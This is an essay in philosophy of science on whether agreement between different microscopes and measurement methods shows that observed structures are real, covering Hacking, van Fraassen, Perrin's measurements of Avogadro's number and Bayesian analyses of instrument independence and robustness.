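The main reason to believe in the gaps between brain cells, and in the dense bodies, is that very different methods agree about them. In 1985 van Fraassen replied to Hacking that two microscopes can agree even if neither shows the specimen as it is. According to Kusch, van Fraassen had two possibilities in mind. People may have adjusted one microscope until its pictures matched the other's, or the specimen may have affected both microscopes in similar ways, so that they produced similar pictures without either being faithful.

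### Did someone make the microscopes agree?

Suppose a laboratory tests a new microscope against an old, trusted one. Whenever the pictures differ, the technicians blame the new instrument and adjust it. The two eventually agree only because of these adjustments, so the new microscope can't confirm what the old one shows. If the old one produced false dots, the new one may now produce them too. This objection is about artifacts, and a realist has as much reason to worry about it as van Fraassen does.

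Its force depends on what people adjusted, and when. *Microscopes* mentions that makers spend years debugging prototypes before a model is ready to sell, but they do this before anyone puts a particular platelet under the lens. Focus, magnification and exposure change the whole picture, and no control on either microscope moves one dot while leaving the others in place. Earlier tuning can therefore make two microscopes show the same width for a platelet, but not the same positions for five dots in a platelet that nobody has looked at before.

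Adjustment could more easily have changed the number of dots. Whether a faint spot counts as a body depends partly on contrast, so someone who wanted a match could have raised the contrast until the counts agreed. Skaer had no such motive because he expected the pictures to differ.

The choice of stain is a harder case. Hacking says that dense bodies do not show up under every technique. If microscopists had tried several stains and kept the one whose spots fell in the right places, they would have selected for agreement. They would have been unlikely to find a match by luck alone, because there are about 75 million ways to place five dots in a hundred distinguishable positions. A stain that matched in slice after slice would have to be responding to something at those positions. But anyone judging the result would still want to know about the stains that failed.

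Kusch thinks people dismiss the worry about adjustment only because they already hold a realist view of microscopes. That seems too strong. A constructive empiricist can investigate who turned which knob, and whether they did so before or after seeing the other picture, just as anyone else can, because these questions are about observable events. In Skaer's case, the answers support Hacking.

Hacking himself later gave adjustment a much larger role. In a 1992 paper he asked why laboratory sciences become stable when experimenters can change so many parts of an experiment. He listed fifteen, including theories, instruments and data, and argued that people modify any or all of them until they fit together. He described the result as "a curious tailor-made fit between our ideas, our apparatus, and our observations" (quoted in Iseda, *Did Hacking Convert?*). He added that people may count something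 as a phenomenon only when a theory can interpret the data.

This sounds close to van Fraassen's view, but Iseda concludes that Hacking had not become an anti-realist. Hacking still distinguished phenomena, which experimenters create, from the entities they work on. He thought that physicists had created the photoelectric effect in its pure state, but not electrons. He also wrote that his thesis had almost nothing to do with the dispute over realism.

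The 1992 paper does bear on artifacts, because if people have spent decades fitting two instruments and their theories to one another, that work may have produced some of the agreement between them. Skaer's experiment was much shorter, and he had to give up his own expectation. So although the paper gives good reason to ask how any two instruments came to agree, it gives little reason to doubt that the dense bodies are real.

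### The same specimen in both microscopes

Van Fraassen also suggested that the agreement needs no hidden structure to explain it. On his account, the two microscopes produce similar images because they work in similar ways on the same specimen. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether the images resemble the specimen.

Two instruments can agree on a pattern that does not look like the specimen. Norton's *Experience Generalized* (2025) describes an X-ray photograph of DNA from Rosalind Franklin's laboratory, which James Watson saw in January 1953. X-rays that scatter from a regular arrangement of molecules leave spots and streaks on film, and in this photograph they formed a black cross. Watson knew that only a helix could produce such a cross, but nothing in DNA is cross-shaped. A second X-ray apparatus would have produced the same cross, and anyone who took it for a picture of the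 molecule would have been wrong. Hacking had used an electron microscope that could switch between ordinary images of a crystal and diffraction patterns, in which things that are close together in the crystal appear far apart.

An electron beam and a fluorescent dye are not similar mechanisms in van Fraassen's sense, but both microscopes use lenses to bring whatever leaves one point of the slice to one point of the picture. If both rearranged the points in the same way, their pictures would still agree. The lettered grid is evidence against this, because a microscope that scrambled positions would have scrambled the letters too. Van Fraassen would object that this relies on the argument of the grid, which he considers circular, though a series of shrinking grids avoids the circularity.

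He suggests that the specimen is the reason for the agreement. If the slice were the same all over, electrons would pass through every part equally, the dye would spread evenly, and any dots would have to come from the microscopes. There would then be no reason for both sets of dots to fall in the same places. So if the specimen explains the agreement, those places must differ from the rest of the slice in some way that affects both electrons and dye.

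That conclusion is modest, since it leaves open the shape and contents of the bodies. But it implies that the microscopes did not create the dots, which is all the argument from coincidence was meant to show. Van Fraassen's explanation therefore gives Hacking what he wanted on the question of artifacts, though how much else the picture shows remains in dispute.

Kusch would concede less and look only for correlations between the visible preparation and the visible images. This is awkward for platelets, because two preparations can look the same to the naked eye and still give micrographs with quite different arrangements of dots. No one can predict the arrangement from how the preparation looks. A constructive empiricist can still say that, when two micrographs show the same preparation, whatever appears in square P of one will appear in square P of the other. This regularity among photographs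 is true and useful, but it does not explain why the micrographs match.

### Does Hacking rely on inference to the best explanation?

Hacking denied that he was explaining the dots, but several critics think he was. In *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, Reiner and Pierson (1995) argue that his case for entities depends on inference to the best explanation as much as other realist arguments do, and is therefore just as weak. Critics of realism doubt that being the best explanation is a sign of truth. If realists reply that realism best explains the success of science, their reply is circular, because it is another inference of the same kind. Reiner and Pierson were writing about the electrons that experimenters spray, but van Fraassen had already made a similar charge against the argument of the grid. On his reading, Hacking believes in the tiny letters because they explain the image better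 than a demon would.

The charge seems correct, since Hacking asks readers to prefer real bodies to a preposterous coincidence, which is a choice between explanations. But some inferences of this kind are safer than others. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects inference to the best explanation as a reason to believe theories, yet accepts inferences to causes because, as Mayo (1986) reports, people can test a causal story independently with a controlled experiment. "The electron beam made the dots" is such a story. The same kind of microscope showed almost no dots in patients with Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome, which counted against the beam regardless of which explanation anyone thought was best.

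There is also a weaker rule that gives nearly the same results. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen pointed out that people who seem to infer that the best explanation is true may be inferring only that it is empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. He did not recommend this rule but, as Norton notes, used it to show that we have no good evidence that people follow the stronger one. When we infer rain from a wet street, the two rules lead to the same conclusion, because rain is observable. For Skaer's pictures, the weaker rule leads to the conclusion that all photographs, past and future, are just as they would be if the bodies were in the platelets.

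Someone who accepts only that the photographs will always be as if the dense bodies were there will expect the same results from the patients as a realist does, and will stop attributing the bodies to the electron beam at the same point. Both can therefore separate dense bodies from artifacts. The charge that Hacking relies on inference to the best explanation affects only the further step of concluding that the bodies are there.

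Norton doubts that van Fraassen can keep even the weaker conclusion, because a prediction about tomorrow's micrograph also goes beyond today's evidence. In 2007 van Fraassen wrote that there is "no purely epistemic warrant for going beyond our evidence". Norton concludes that constructive empiricism rests on scepticism about all learning from experience. If so, microscopes are no special problem for it, because the same scepticism would apply to puddles. But van Fraassen would not call the prediction irrational, because he thinks how far we go beyond our evidence is partly up to us.

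Hilary Putnam suspected that Hacking had offered no argument, only "a psychological observation about what convinces us". Reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, he compared the slogan about spraying electrons to Samuel Johnson's attempt to refute Bishop Berkeley by kicking a stone. Berkeley held that the world ultimately consists of minds and their sense-impressions. He never doubted that people can kick stones, so kicking one did not refute him.

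*Microscopes* does invite this suspicion. Hacking keeps saying that "we are convinced", and the story of Skaer's five minutes is about a man changing his mind. But Hacking also says that agreement is an excellent reason, and he gives premises, which van Fraassen attacked. The comparison with Johnson also fails in one respect. The stone would have felt the same whether or not Berkeley was right, but Skaer's fluorescence pictures would probably have looked different if the beam had made the dots. So Putnam's complaint is a good one if Hacking is answering van Fraassen, but a poor one if he is answering Bichat.

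Putnam also objected that nothing we manipulate comes with its own description. Physicists can describe the same experiment as acting on an electromagnetic field or as involving forces that act at a distance. This objection is weaker against the term "dense body" than against "electron" because "dense body" implies so little about what the object is.

### Rainbows and public hallucinations

Seventeenth-century enthusiasts thought of the microscope as a window onto an invisible world. Henry Power expected it to reveal the atoms of light. In 2001 van Fraassen proposed thinking of microscopes instead as engines that create new observable phenomena, namely images. Theories have to account for these images, as they do for the pattern that iron filings make around a magnet.

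Van Fraassen compares microscope images to rainbows. Two people who stand apart see a rainbow against different parts of the cloud, so there is no coloured arch in either place. But a rainbow is public, unlike a dream. Cameras record it, and it always appears at the same angle, about 42 degrees. He calls such things public hallucinations, and he includes mirages, shadows and reflections in water. Some of these, such as the reflection of a tree, are pictures of something real, and others are not. In his 2008 book *Scientific Representation*, he drew up a chart of images and put the microscope image among the pictures of real things, but in brackets to show that he was neutral about it.

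Van Fraassen's view is less hostile to microscopes than the word "hallucination" suggests. He grants that people can consistently treat a microscope image as an image of a real thing, which they can't do with a rainbow, but he denies that they have to. He uses elementary particles as a warning. Early in the twentieth century, experiments produced effects that nearly everyone took for traces of small, lasting, individual bodies. Physicists later found that the number of particles present can be indefinite, and can differ between observers who are moving differently. He thinks this makes particles more like rainbows than people had supposed.

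The rainbow is also a good test case for artifacts. It moves against the clouds when the observer moves. Hacking's puddles on the hot road stay where they are, and so do the dense bodies when an experimenter switches from an electron microscope to a fluorescence microscope. Van Fraassen says his comparison does not depend on microscope images lacking this stability. His account lets someone remain agnostic about microscopic things, but it gives no new reason to suspect that the dots are artifacts.

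### Can people see through the eyepiece?

Paul Teller accepted van Fraassen's account for some instruments but not for microscopes. He granted that a spectroscope produces a spectrum on a plate and that the physicist looks at the plate. But someone looking through a microscope, he argued, has no plate to look at and sees the paramecium itself. Saying that this person sees only an image would be like saying that we never see tables, only our sensations of them.

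Van Fraassen replied that if the microscope's output goes to a screen, most people will soon agree that they are looking at an image, although the lenses and the specimen are the same. He also distinguished what happens to a person from what the person takes it to be. For example, someone can trip over a marmot and think it was a cat. Teller's feeling that he sees a real paramecium is a judgement about what is happening to him, and it could be wrong.

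Teller's argument would not help with dense bodies in any case, because Skaer was looking at photographs, and no eyepiece could let him see electrons. Hacking thought it unimportant whether anyone looks through the instrument, and preferred to say that we see *with* a microscope.

Marc Alspector-Kelly (2004) argued against giving the naked eye special status. In reply to van Fraassen's contrast between a reflected tree and a paramecium, he argued that even looking straight at a tree involves assuming that light is following the usual laws and that the scene is not a trick, like the rooms psychologists build to make people look like giants or dwarfs. He argued that an instrument deserves trust if what it shows depends reliably on what is there and matches it closely. Good microscopes can do as well as eyes on both counts. Scientists measure how well they do, and ignoring those measurements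 is hardly consistent with empiricism.

Kusch defends van Fraassen on each point. Children see trees without being able to rule out trick rooms, whereas, according to the manuals, an electron microscopist must know and exclude a long list of possible errors. Kusch also thinks that a constructive empiricist has to believe some theory of human eyesight to say what is observable, but can use theories of the microscope without believing everything in them. He thinks so many people find this hard to accept because realism about microscopes has become part of how they experience looking through them. If so, the feeling of seeing a real structure cannot be independent evidence for realism.

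This is a plausible account of Teller's experience, though it explains less of Skaer's. Skaer no doubt took a realist view of platelets, but he was looking for artifacts, and the pictures changed his mind. He could not have predicted from a general belief in microscopes how this comparison would come out.

### Practice without belief

Hacking put great weight on what people do under a microscope, and van Fraassen's 1985 reply did not address that. Seager tries to address it by comparing work within a scientific theory to entering a virtual reality. People in a virtual world can use tools, make mistakes and become skilful without believing that the objects around them exist. By the same reasoning, a biologist could learn to inject a cell while remaining agnostic about whether cells exist.

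The comparison does show that skill doesn't have to lead to belief. But virtual worlds can have artifacts too. A user who notices a flickering object can find out whether it belongs to the world or comes from a fault in the headset by asking if someone with a different headset sees it too. This check relies on the argument from coincidence, and neither person has to believe that the world is real.

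Some manipulations have effects that people can see without an instrument. Larraín (2024), in *Should We Believe in Cells, or Just Remain Agnostic about Them?*, recalls a mite that is just visible to the naked eye, although its legs are not. When experimenters remove the legs under a dissecting microscope, the mite stops moving, and they can see this without the microscope. A constructive empiricist can describe this as a regularity too, in which certain movements of a scalpel are followed by a motionless mite. That description is accurate, but it omits why the experimenters moved the scalpel that way.

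Seager's strongest point is that nobody can check a microscopic specimen against what specialists in aerial imaging call ground truth. Those specialists can interpret infrared pictures of farmland because somebody once walked out to a real potato field and compared it with the picture. Larraín replies that frog eggs allow a similar check for cells. Some are several millimetres across, and a fertilised egg divides into smaller and smaller cells, which people can watch without an instrument until the cells become too small to see. Under a microscope, the later cells look like the earlier ones.

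This is a biological version of the series of shrinking grids. Larraín presents it as a chain of similarities, in which the image of a small cell is like the image of a large one, which is like the large cell itself. Such chains can fail because small differences add up. Magnus's argument from the grids seems safer here, since it relies on the microscope having passed a test on cells that people could see.

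But nobody has seen the contents of a cell with the naked eye, so Larraín returns to Hacking's argument from coincidence. His example is the peroxisome, a compartment between 0.2 and 1 micrometre across, about the size of a dense body or somewhat larger. Certain drugs greatly increase the number of peroxisomes in electron micrographs. Biochemists can also break cells open and separate the contents by size and density in a centrifuge. After the same drug treatment, the fraction that contains peroxisomes shows more activity of catalase, an enzyme found in them. The enzyme measurement involves no image. Its agreement with the micrographs is also harder to explain away than a match between two still pictures, because both results changed when the cells were treated.

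Norton would drop the question of seeing. In *Experience Generalized* he argues that human sight was never a good standard, since it is prone to illusions. He thinks experience has authority because an unbroken physical process connects us to the thing we want to know about, whether or not that process includes an eye. In ptychography, for example, a microscope takes many overlapping images that look like blurs, and a computer works out from them what the specimen is like. The result is informative even though nobody sees the specimen at any stage.

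This is an attractive answer to van Fraassen because it removes the reason for drawing the line at human eyes. It doesn't answer Bichat, though, since an unbroken physical process also connects a brain to a micrograph in which its cells are packed too tightly. Norton recognises this and adds that we must be able to distinguish the object's properties from artifacts.

One of his own examples shows how agreement can help with that. The LIGO observatory looks for gravitational waves with two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, in Washington State and Louisiana. Each has two arms four kilometres long and measures changes in their length as small as a thousandth of the width of a proton. Local noise could easily produce such changes, so the physicists count a signal only if both detectors record closely matching ones. The match shows that the disturbance was not local. To identify its cause,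 such as a merger of two black holes, the physicists compare the signal's shape with curves calculated from general relativity. Since the detectors work in the same way, their agreement is good protection against local noise, such as a passing lorry, but not against a mistake in their shared design.

### Perrin and the number of molecules

Philosophers' favourite example of agreement is the measurement of Avogadro's number, *N*, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, about 6 × 10²³. In the early twentieth century the French physicist Jean Perrin collected many ways of determining it. Coko, in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, counts thirteen, including three that Perrin based on Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Others used phenomena such as the blue of the sky. Castellani, in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*,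 treats the case as a standard example of robustness, in which several methods give the same result.

Two of the routes show how different the calculations were. One starts from electricity. The charge *F* that passes when a current breaks up a standard amount of hydrochloric acid is easy to measure. If each hydrogen ion carries the same small charge *e*, then

*N e* = *F*

With the modern values, *F* is about 96,500 coulombs and *e* about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, which gives *N* ≈ 6 × 10²³. Another route starts from grains suspended in water. Perrin assumed that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule. In that case the grains should thin out with height, as the air does above the earth, so that the number at height *h* is

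*n*(*h*) = *n*(0) e^(−*N w h* / *R T*)

where *w* is the weight of a grain less the weight of the water it displaces, *T* the temperature and *R* the gas constant. By counting grains at different heights, Perrin could work out *N*.

Wesley Salmon took the agreement as evidence of a common cause. If there were no molecules, there would be no reason for a measurement of electric charge and a count of settling grains to lead to the same enormous number. Hacking's argument about the dots has the same form.

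Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, thinks that Salmon and others have misread what Perrin achieved. On his account, the trouble with the molecular theory in the nineteenth century was that it contained quantities that nobody could measure, or that came out differently when measured in different ways. In the 1830s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas tried to improve the theory, and found that his measurements of the vapours of mercury and sulphur did not fit it. He then said that if he had his way, he would erase the word "atom" from science. Philosophers often quote this remark as a protest against unobservable things, but just before it Dumas had said that he took the chemists' atoms to be groups of molecules.

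According to van Fraassen, a good theory must let us determine each of its important quantities by measurement, and different measurements must give the same value. He takes the second requirement from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who called it concordance. Perrin showed that the molecular theory met both. But what counts as measuring *N* depends on the theory itself. We can't infer *N* from counting grains unless we assume that grains behave like very large molecules. So in van Fraassen's view, Perrin gave the theory the empirical support it had lacked, without proving to a neutral judge that molecules exist.

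Van Fraassen holds that a theory can help to interpret its own evidence and still be tested by it, provided it meets a condition from Clark Glymour. The same measurements must have been able to produce results that refuted the hypothesis. For example, the gas law says that pressure times volume equals *R* times temperature. Suppose one reading gives a pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30, in some suitable units. Then *R* is 0.2. If a second reading gives 3, 1 and 15, *R* is 0.2 again. But if the second temperature had been 11, *R* would have come out as about 0.27. No single value would have fitted both readings, so they would have contradicted the law even though it was used to calculate *R*.

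Salmon and van Fraassen can therefore agree that Perrin's result was an achievement, and that the value of *N* is not an artifact of any one procedure. They disagree about whether the result obliges anyone to believe in molecules. Van Fraassen's reading suits Perrin better than it would suit Skaer, who needed no theory of dense bodies to see that the dots were in the same places. Perrin's calculations all used some part of the molecular theory, and a mistake in a shared assumption could have affected several of them. But to produce the agreement, the mistake would have had to change the results of quite different formulas by nearly the same factor. That could easily happen among the three Brownian procedures, which all treat a grain as a large molecule. It is much harder to see how the same mistake could have entered the calculation from electric charge.

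## How much should agreement raise our confidence, and what makes instruments independent?

Dense bodies and Avogadro's number both seem to be robust results, provided that the methods behind them are independent. Hacking didn't say how unrelated two instruments must be before their agreement counts. If we express the argument in probabilities, the improbability of the coincidence soon stops mattering, and our confidence depends almost entirely on what the instruments share.

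### Ten matching dots

Suppose that an electron micrograph of a platelet shows ten dots, and that a fluorescence microscope can distinguish a hundred places in the same platelet. Somebody then takes the fluorescence picture and finds ten dots in exactly the same places. There are

100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 17.3 trillion

ways to choose ten places out of a hundred (100! means 100 × 99 × 98 and so on down to 1). If the dots were false and fell at random, the two pictures would match about 6 times in 100 trillion.

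This number depends on the assumptions, but it stays tiny if they change. At least eight of the ten dots would match by luck about once in 96 million attempts. If false dots could fall in only twenty of the places, perhaps because they avoid the edge of the platelet, all ten would still match by luck only about once in 185,000 attempts.

But false dots need not fall at random. The two pictures may have a shared source of error, which means anything common to both methods that could make them show the same false result. With platelets the obvious candidate is preparation. A fixative might create small clumps that stop electrons and also soak up the dye. Let *c* be the probability that, if the bodies are not real, a shared error makes the pictures match. The probability of a match without real bodies is then

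*c* + (1 − *c*) / 17.3 trillion

and the second term is negligible unless *c* is practically zero. Take *c* = 0.05. Real bodies would not always produce a match either, because the dye can miss one or the electron beam can damage the slice, so let the probability of a match be 0.8 if they are real. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the match is if the bodies are real than if they are not. Here it is

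0.8 / 0.05 = 16

The odds after the match are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Someone who began with even odds should now put the odds that the bodies are real at 16 to 1, or about 94%. Skaer expected artifacts, so he might have started at 1 to 4, and the match would have taken him to 4 to 1, or 80%. A mismatch would have counted against the bodies being real, and with the same numbers it would have lowered a probability of 50% to about 17%.

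If the two methods shared no source of error, the likelihood ratio would be about 14 trillion. A one-in-twenty chance of a shared error reduces it to 16.

### Why more dots stop helping

The table shows the likelihood ratio for different numbers of matching dots, with the probability of a match still at 0.8 if the dots are real.

| Matching dots | No shared error (*c* = 0) | Shared error possible (*c* = 0.05) |
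|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 3,960 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 129,000 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 60 million | 16.0 |
| 10 | 14 trillion | 16.0 |

Without a shared error, each new dot makes the evidence much stronger. With one, anything beyond the second dot adds almost nothing. A real structure produces a match with a probability of at most 1, and a false one with a probability of at least *c*, so

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / *c*

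For *c* = 0.05 the limit is 20, so someone who starts with even odds can never get beyond 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%, however many dots match.

More instruments don't help if they have the same weakness, because their agreement is evidence against chance but not against a common cause. Suppose a third microscope examines the same slice and its picture matches too. If the bodies are real, the third match had a probability of 0.8. But if the fixative left clumps that every microscope can detect, the match was certain. The ratio for all three pictures is 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.05 = 12.8, so confidence falls slightly, to about 93%. Even if the third microscope never missed a real body, the ratio would only stay at 16.

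The value 0.05 is invented. Estimating the true value of *c* requires knowing how the specimen was prepared and how that preparation affects tissue, which counting dots can't reveal. There is good reason to think *c* is small for dense bodies, because they also appear in whole platelets that have not been fixed or stained. But if we examined the same chemically fixed brain tissue with two different microscopes, *c* would be close to 1, because both would show tightly packed cells. Their agreement would be worthless as evidence that cells are packed that tightly in living brain.

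Hacking could accept all this, because he concluded only that the two microscopes had not produced the dots. But the arithmetic does affect what a researcher should do next. Halving *c* doubles the ratio, so the researcher may learn more from a day investigating the fixative than from a year photographing further slices.

### Unrelated physics and unrelated failures

Hacking judged instruments' independence by their physics, and he applied this standard generously. Light microscopes all use light, but in *Microscopes* he counts polarization, interference and fluorescence as unrelated aspects of it.

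Unrelated physics makes part of *c* small, because a fault in an electron beam has no obvious way of affecting a fluorescent dye. But it doesn't prevent both instruments from sharing errors introduced before the specimen was imaged, just as two methods of reading a neural network can use different mathematics and still share errors in the same recorded data. Different physics isn't always necessary to find such errors either. Korogod and colleagues revealed the missing gaps between brain cells by changing the preparation and keeping the same kind of microscope.

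Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, judges whether methods are independent by how they fail. He starts from the philosopher C. S. Peirce's remark that reasoning should be like a cable, whose many thin fibres support one another, and not like a chain. If each step of an argument has a small probability *p* of being wrong, a chain of *m* steps is sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, so an argument with a hundred steps that are each 99% reliable is sound only about 37% of the time. But if *m* methods reach the same conclusion separately, each with probability *p* of failing, and their failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is only *p*^*m*. Three such methods that each go wrong one time in ten will all go wrong one time in a thousand.

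If each microscope has a 30% chance of producing false dots, both will do so 9% of the time. The chance that their false dots match is much lower, because the dots will almost never be in the same places unless something puts them there. So for Hacking's argument, two instruments are independent if their errors have no common source, meaning that an error in one doesn't make the same error more likely in the other. How good each microscope is doesn't determine whether the pair meets this condition.

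Wimsatt warns that methods can seem independent when they are not, and calls the result illusory robustness. His example is group selection, the idea that some traits spread because they help whole groups survive and multiply. Biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of the process, and nearly all implied that it would rarely matter. But when Michael Wade tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles, selection between groups was strong enough to overwhelm selection between individuals under a wide range of conditions.

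Wade re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker than it is. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although biologists since Darwin had known that differences in reproduction have a much larger effect.

Wimsatt blames the bias on a shared habit of thinking of a group as a mere collection of individuals. A shared wish to discredit group selection can't explain it, because some of the modellers were sympathetic to the idea. The models differed in many ways, and anyone who had counted only the differences would have thought their agreement impressive.

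### When one instrument used twice beats two instruments

*Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) showed that the variety-of-evidence thesis can be false. This thesis is the claim that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Most people would expect, for example, two different instruments to support a conclusion better than one instrument used twice.

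They define independence by conditional probability. Two instruments are independent if, once we know whether there is a body at a certain place in the platelet, a positive reading from one does not change the probability of a positive reading from the other. In their model, each instrument has probability *r* of being perfectly reliable and is otherwise useless. A useless instrument gives positive readings at random, with probability *a*, regardless of what is in the specimen.

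If there is a body, a positive reading can come from either sort of instrument. If there is none, it can come only from a useless one. In a slightly simplified version of the model, the likelihood ratio for one positive reading is therefore

[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [(1 − *r*)*a*]

With *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.2, this is 2.25. Positive readings from two independent instruments give 2.25 × 2.25, or about 5.1. But when the same instrument gives both readings, it is either reliable both times or useless both times, and the ratio is

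[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*²] / [(1 − *r*)*a*²] = 7.25

Someone who starts with even odds should be about 84% confident after readings from two instruments, and about 88% after two readings from a single instrument.

Two positive readings from one instrument are better evidence of a body than one from each of two instruments whenever (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is more than one half, where *a* is the chance that a useless instrument gives a positive reading and *r* is the chance that an instrument is reliable. This happens when the instruments are probably useless and useless ones seldom give positive readings. A useless instrument would then very seldom give two positive readings, so two from the same instrument are good evidence that it is reliable, and if it is reliable, there must be a body. One reading from each of two instruments is weaker evidence of reliability because neither instrument has been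 checked twice.

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) accepts the mathematics but doubts that unreliable instruments in science behave this way. Suppose an economist uses a correlation across several countries to decide whether long unemployment benefits cause unemployment in France. If some third factor distorts the correlation, repeating the calculation will give the same misleading number. The two results would match even if the data had nothing to do with benefits or unemployment.

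Claveau therefore replaces the random instrument with a biased one, which gives the same reading every time, whatever is in the specimen. A second positive reading from the same instrument now leaves the ratio at 2.25, while two independent instruments still give 5.1. In this version, full independence is always better than full dependence as long as the instruments have some chance of being reliable.

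The two models give different results because *c* behaves differently in each. If a useless instrument is random, the probability that its errors produce *n* positive readings in a row is (1 − *r*)*a*^*n*, which shrinks with every repetition, so the limit of 1/*c* keeps rising. If the instrument is biased, the probability stays at (1 − *r*)*a*. Repeating a measurement therefore helps with errors that change from one reading to the next, such as electrical noise in a camera, but not with errors that stay the same, such as a clump that the fixative left in the slice.

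In 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Claveau thinks repeating the experiment with the same equipment would have impressed nobody, because other physicists already suspected a hidden bias. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from CERN but a different detector. If ICARUS had agreed with OPERA, that would have counted against a fault in OPERA's detector, but not against a fault in the beam. In the end, the official explanation was a defect in OPERA's detector.

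Most pairs of instruments are partly independent in this way, and Claveau found a new exception to the thesis among them, in which a small increase in independence weakens the evidence. He measures independence with a number *d*, which is 0 when the instruments are always reliable or biased together and 1 when they are fully independent. Suppose an instrument has only a 2% chance of being reliable and, if it is unreliable, a 95% chance of being biased towards positive readings. Two positive readings give a likelihood ratio of 1.021 when *d* is 0, 1.015 when it is 0.1, and 1.043 when it is 1. The second reading slightly lowers confidence when *d* is 0.1, because it is mostly evidence that both instruments are biased.

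This exception should not worry microscopists much. The effect is tiny here, and in Claveau's model it occurs only if each instrument is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. The exception also depends on how he defines *d*. If *d* is instead the probability that the instruments are fully independent, with full dependence as the only alternative, the ratio always rises with *d*. In the example, it goes from 1.021 to 1.024 when *d* is 0.1. But Claveau and Grenier later found that the thesis can also fail for instruments that are probably reliable. Variety is still the better choice when the main worry is a systematic error, as long as the second instrument does not share it.

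### Removing one rival at a time

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on independence. His main example is Brownian motion, which Perrin later used to measure molecules. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown was looking at pollen from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* when he noticed tiny particles moving in the water. He suspected that the motion was peculiar to that pollen, so he tried other plants and saw it again. The motion might still have come from some vital force in living matter, but when Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, the particles still moved.

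Brown's experiments were very similar. In each, he suspended small particles in water and watched them through a microscope, so anything misleading about the lighting or the container could have affected them all. They were not independent in Wimsatt's sense, because a failure in one would have made failures in the others more likely. They also did not meet Bovens and Hartmann's condition. If the particles moved because of something in pollen, for example, seeing the motion in one kind of pollen would make it more likely in the next. Yet each new material clearly strengthened the case that the motion came from the liquid.

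Schupbach's explanation is that each experiment ruled out a rival hypothesis. A new method is useful if we would expect the result to recur if the favoured hypothesis is true, but to disappear if some remaining rival is true. The two methods can otherwise be alike. Bacteriologists used the same reasoning against mesosomes, structures they had seen inside bacteria, when they found that the structures' appearance depended on how they prepared the samples.

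For the ten dots, this means dividing *c* into its causes. Suppose that 0.04 of the 0.05 comes from the fixative and 0.01 from everything else. After the first match, someone who began with even odds should believe:

- with 94.1% confidence that the bodies are real
- with 4.7% confidence that the fixative made them
- with 1.2% confidence that some other shared error did.

Suppose somebody had also photographed the same platelet alive, before fixing it, and the dots were already in those places. That would rule out the fixative as their cause. Even if the remaining errors were certain to produce the new match, while real bodies had only a 0.8 chance of doing so, confidence in the bodies would rise to about 98.5%. By contrast, adding the third microscope, which was used on the same fixed slice, lowered it to 93%.

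This is more useful advice than "use unrelated instruments", because it indicates which picture to take next. It also explains why the live photograph is valuable even if it comes from the same fluorescence microscope. In Schupbach's calculations, the gain in confidence depends on how plausible the rival explanation was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. Ruling out an absurd explanation therefore adds very little confidence, however ingenious the experiment.

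However, nobody can design an experiment to exclude an error that nobody has thought of. Schupbach allows for such errors with a catch-all hypothesis, which covers every possibility other than the favoured explanation and its named rival. In the example, this is the 0.01 that remains after the live photograph, and it still limits the likelihood ratio to 100. Hacking's preference for very different physics has an advantage here, because changing many things at once may remove an error that nobody had thought of. But when two very different methods disagree, it is harder to tell which difference was responsible.

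Schupbach means his account to cover mathematical models as well as experiments, and *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines its limits when applied to models. The dozen models of group selection suggest one difficulty, which is that modellers can remove an unrealistic assumption only after noticing it. The five assumptions that caused the problem in those models had seemed natural to nearly everyone.

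### When methods agree about too much

Psychologists often try to measure traits, such as honesty, that they cannot observe directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every test score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. Two scores may agree because they measure the same trait, or because the same method distorted both. A researcher who measures only one trait may be unable to tell which explanation is right.

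Their remedy is to measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated. One of their examples uses data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934 on four traits in schoolchildren: courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. Classmates rated the children on each trait, and the children also took a word-association test.

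| Comparison | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Same trait, classmates' ratings both times | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Different traits, classmates' ratings both times | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| Same trait, ratings against word-association test | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| Different traits, ratings against word-association test | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The ratings of honesty agreed with the ratings of courtesy almost as well as they agreed with themselves, but hardly at all with the other test of honesty. The likely reason is the halo effect, in which raters let their general impression of someone influence every judgement. In 1920 E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, which he thought unreasonably high. If two groups of classmates had rated only honesty, they might have agreed very well, and a psychologist might have concluded that both groups were good judges of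 it.

Campbell and Fiske require both convergent validity, which means that different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant validity, which means that a method gives different results for different traits. Two measurements of honesty by different methods should agree with each other more than either agrees with a measurement of courtesy, even one made by the same method. The relations between traits should also be similar across methods. Many published tests failed these requirements.

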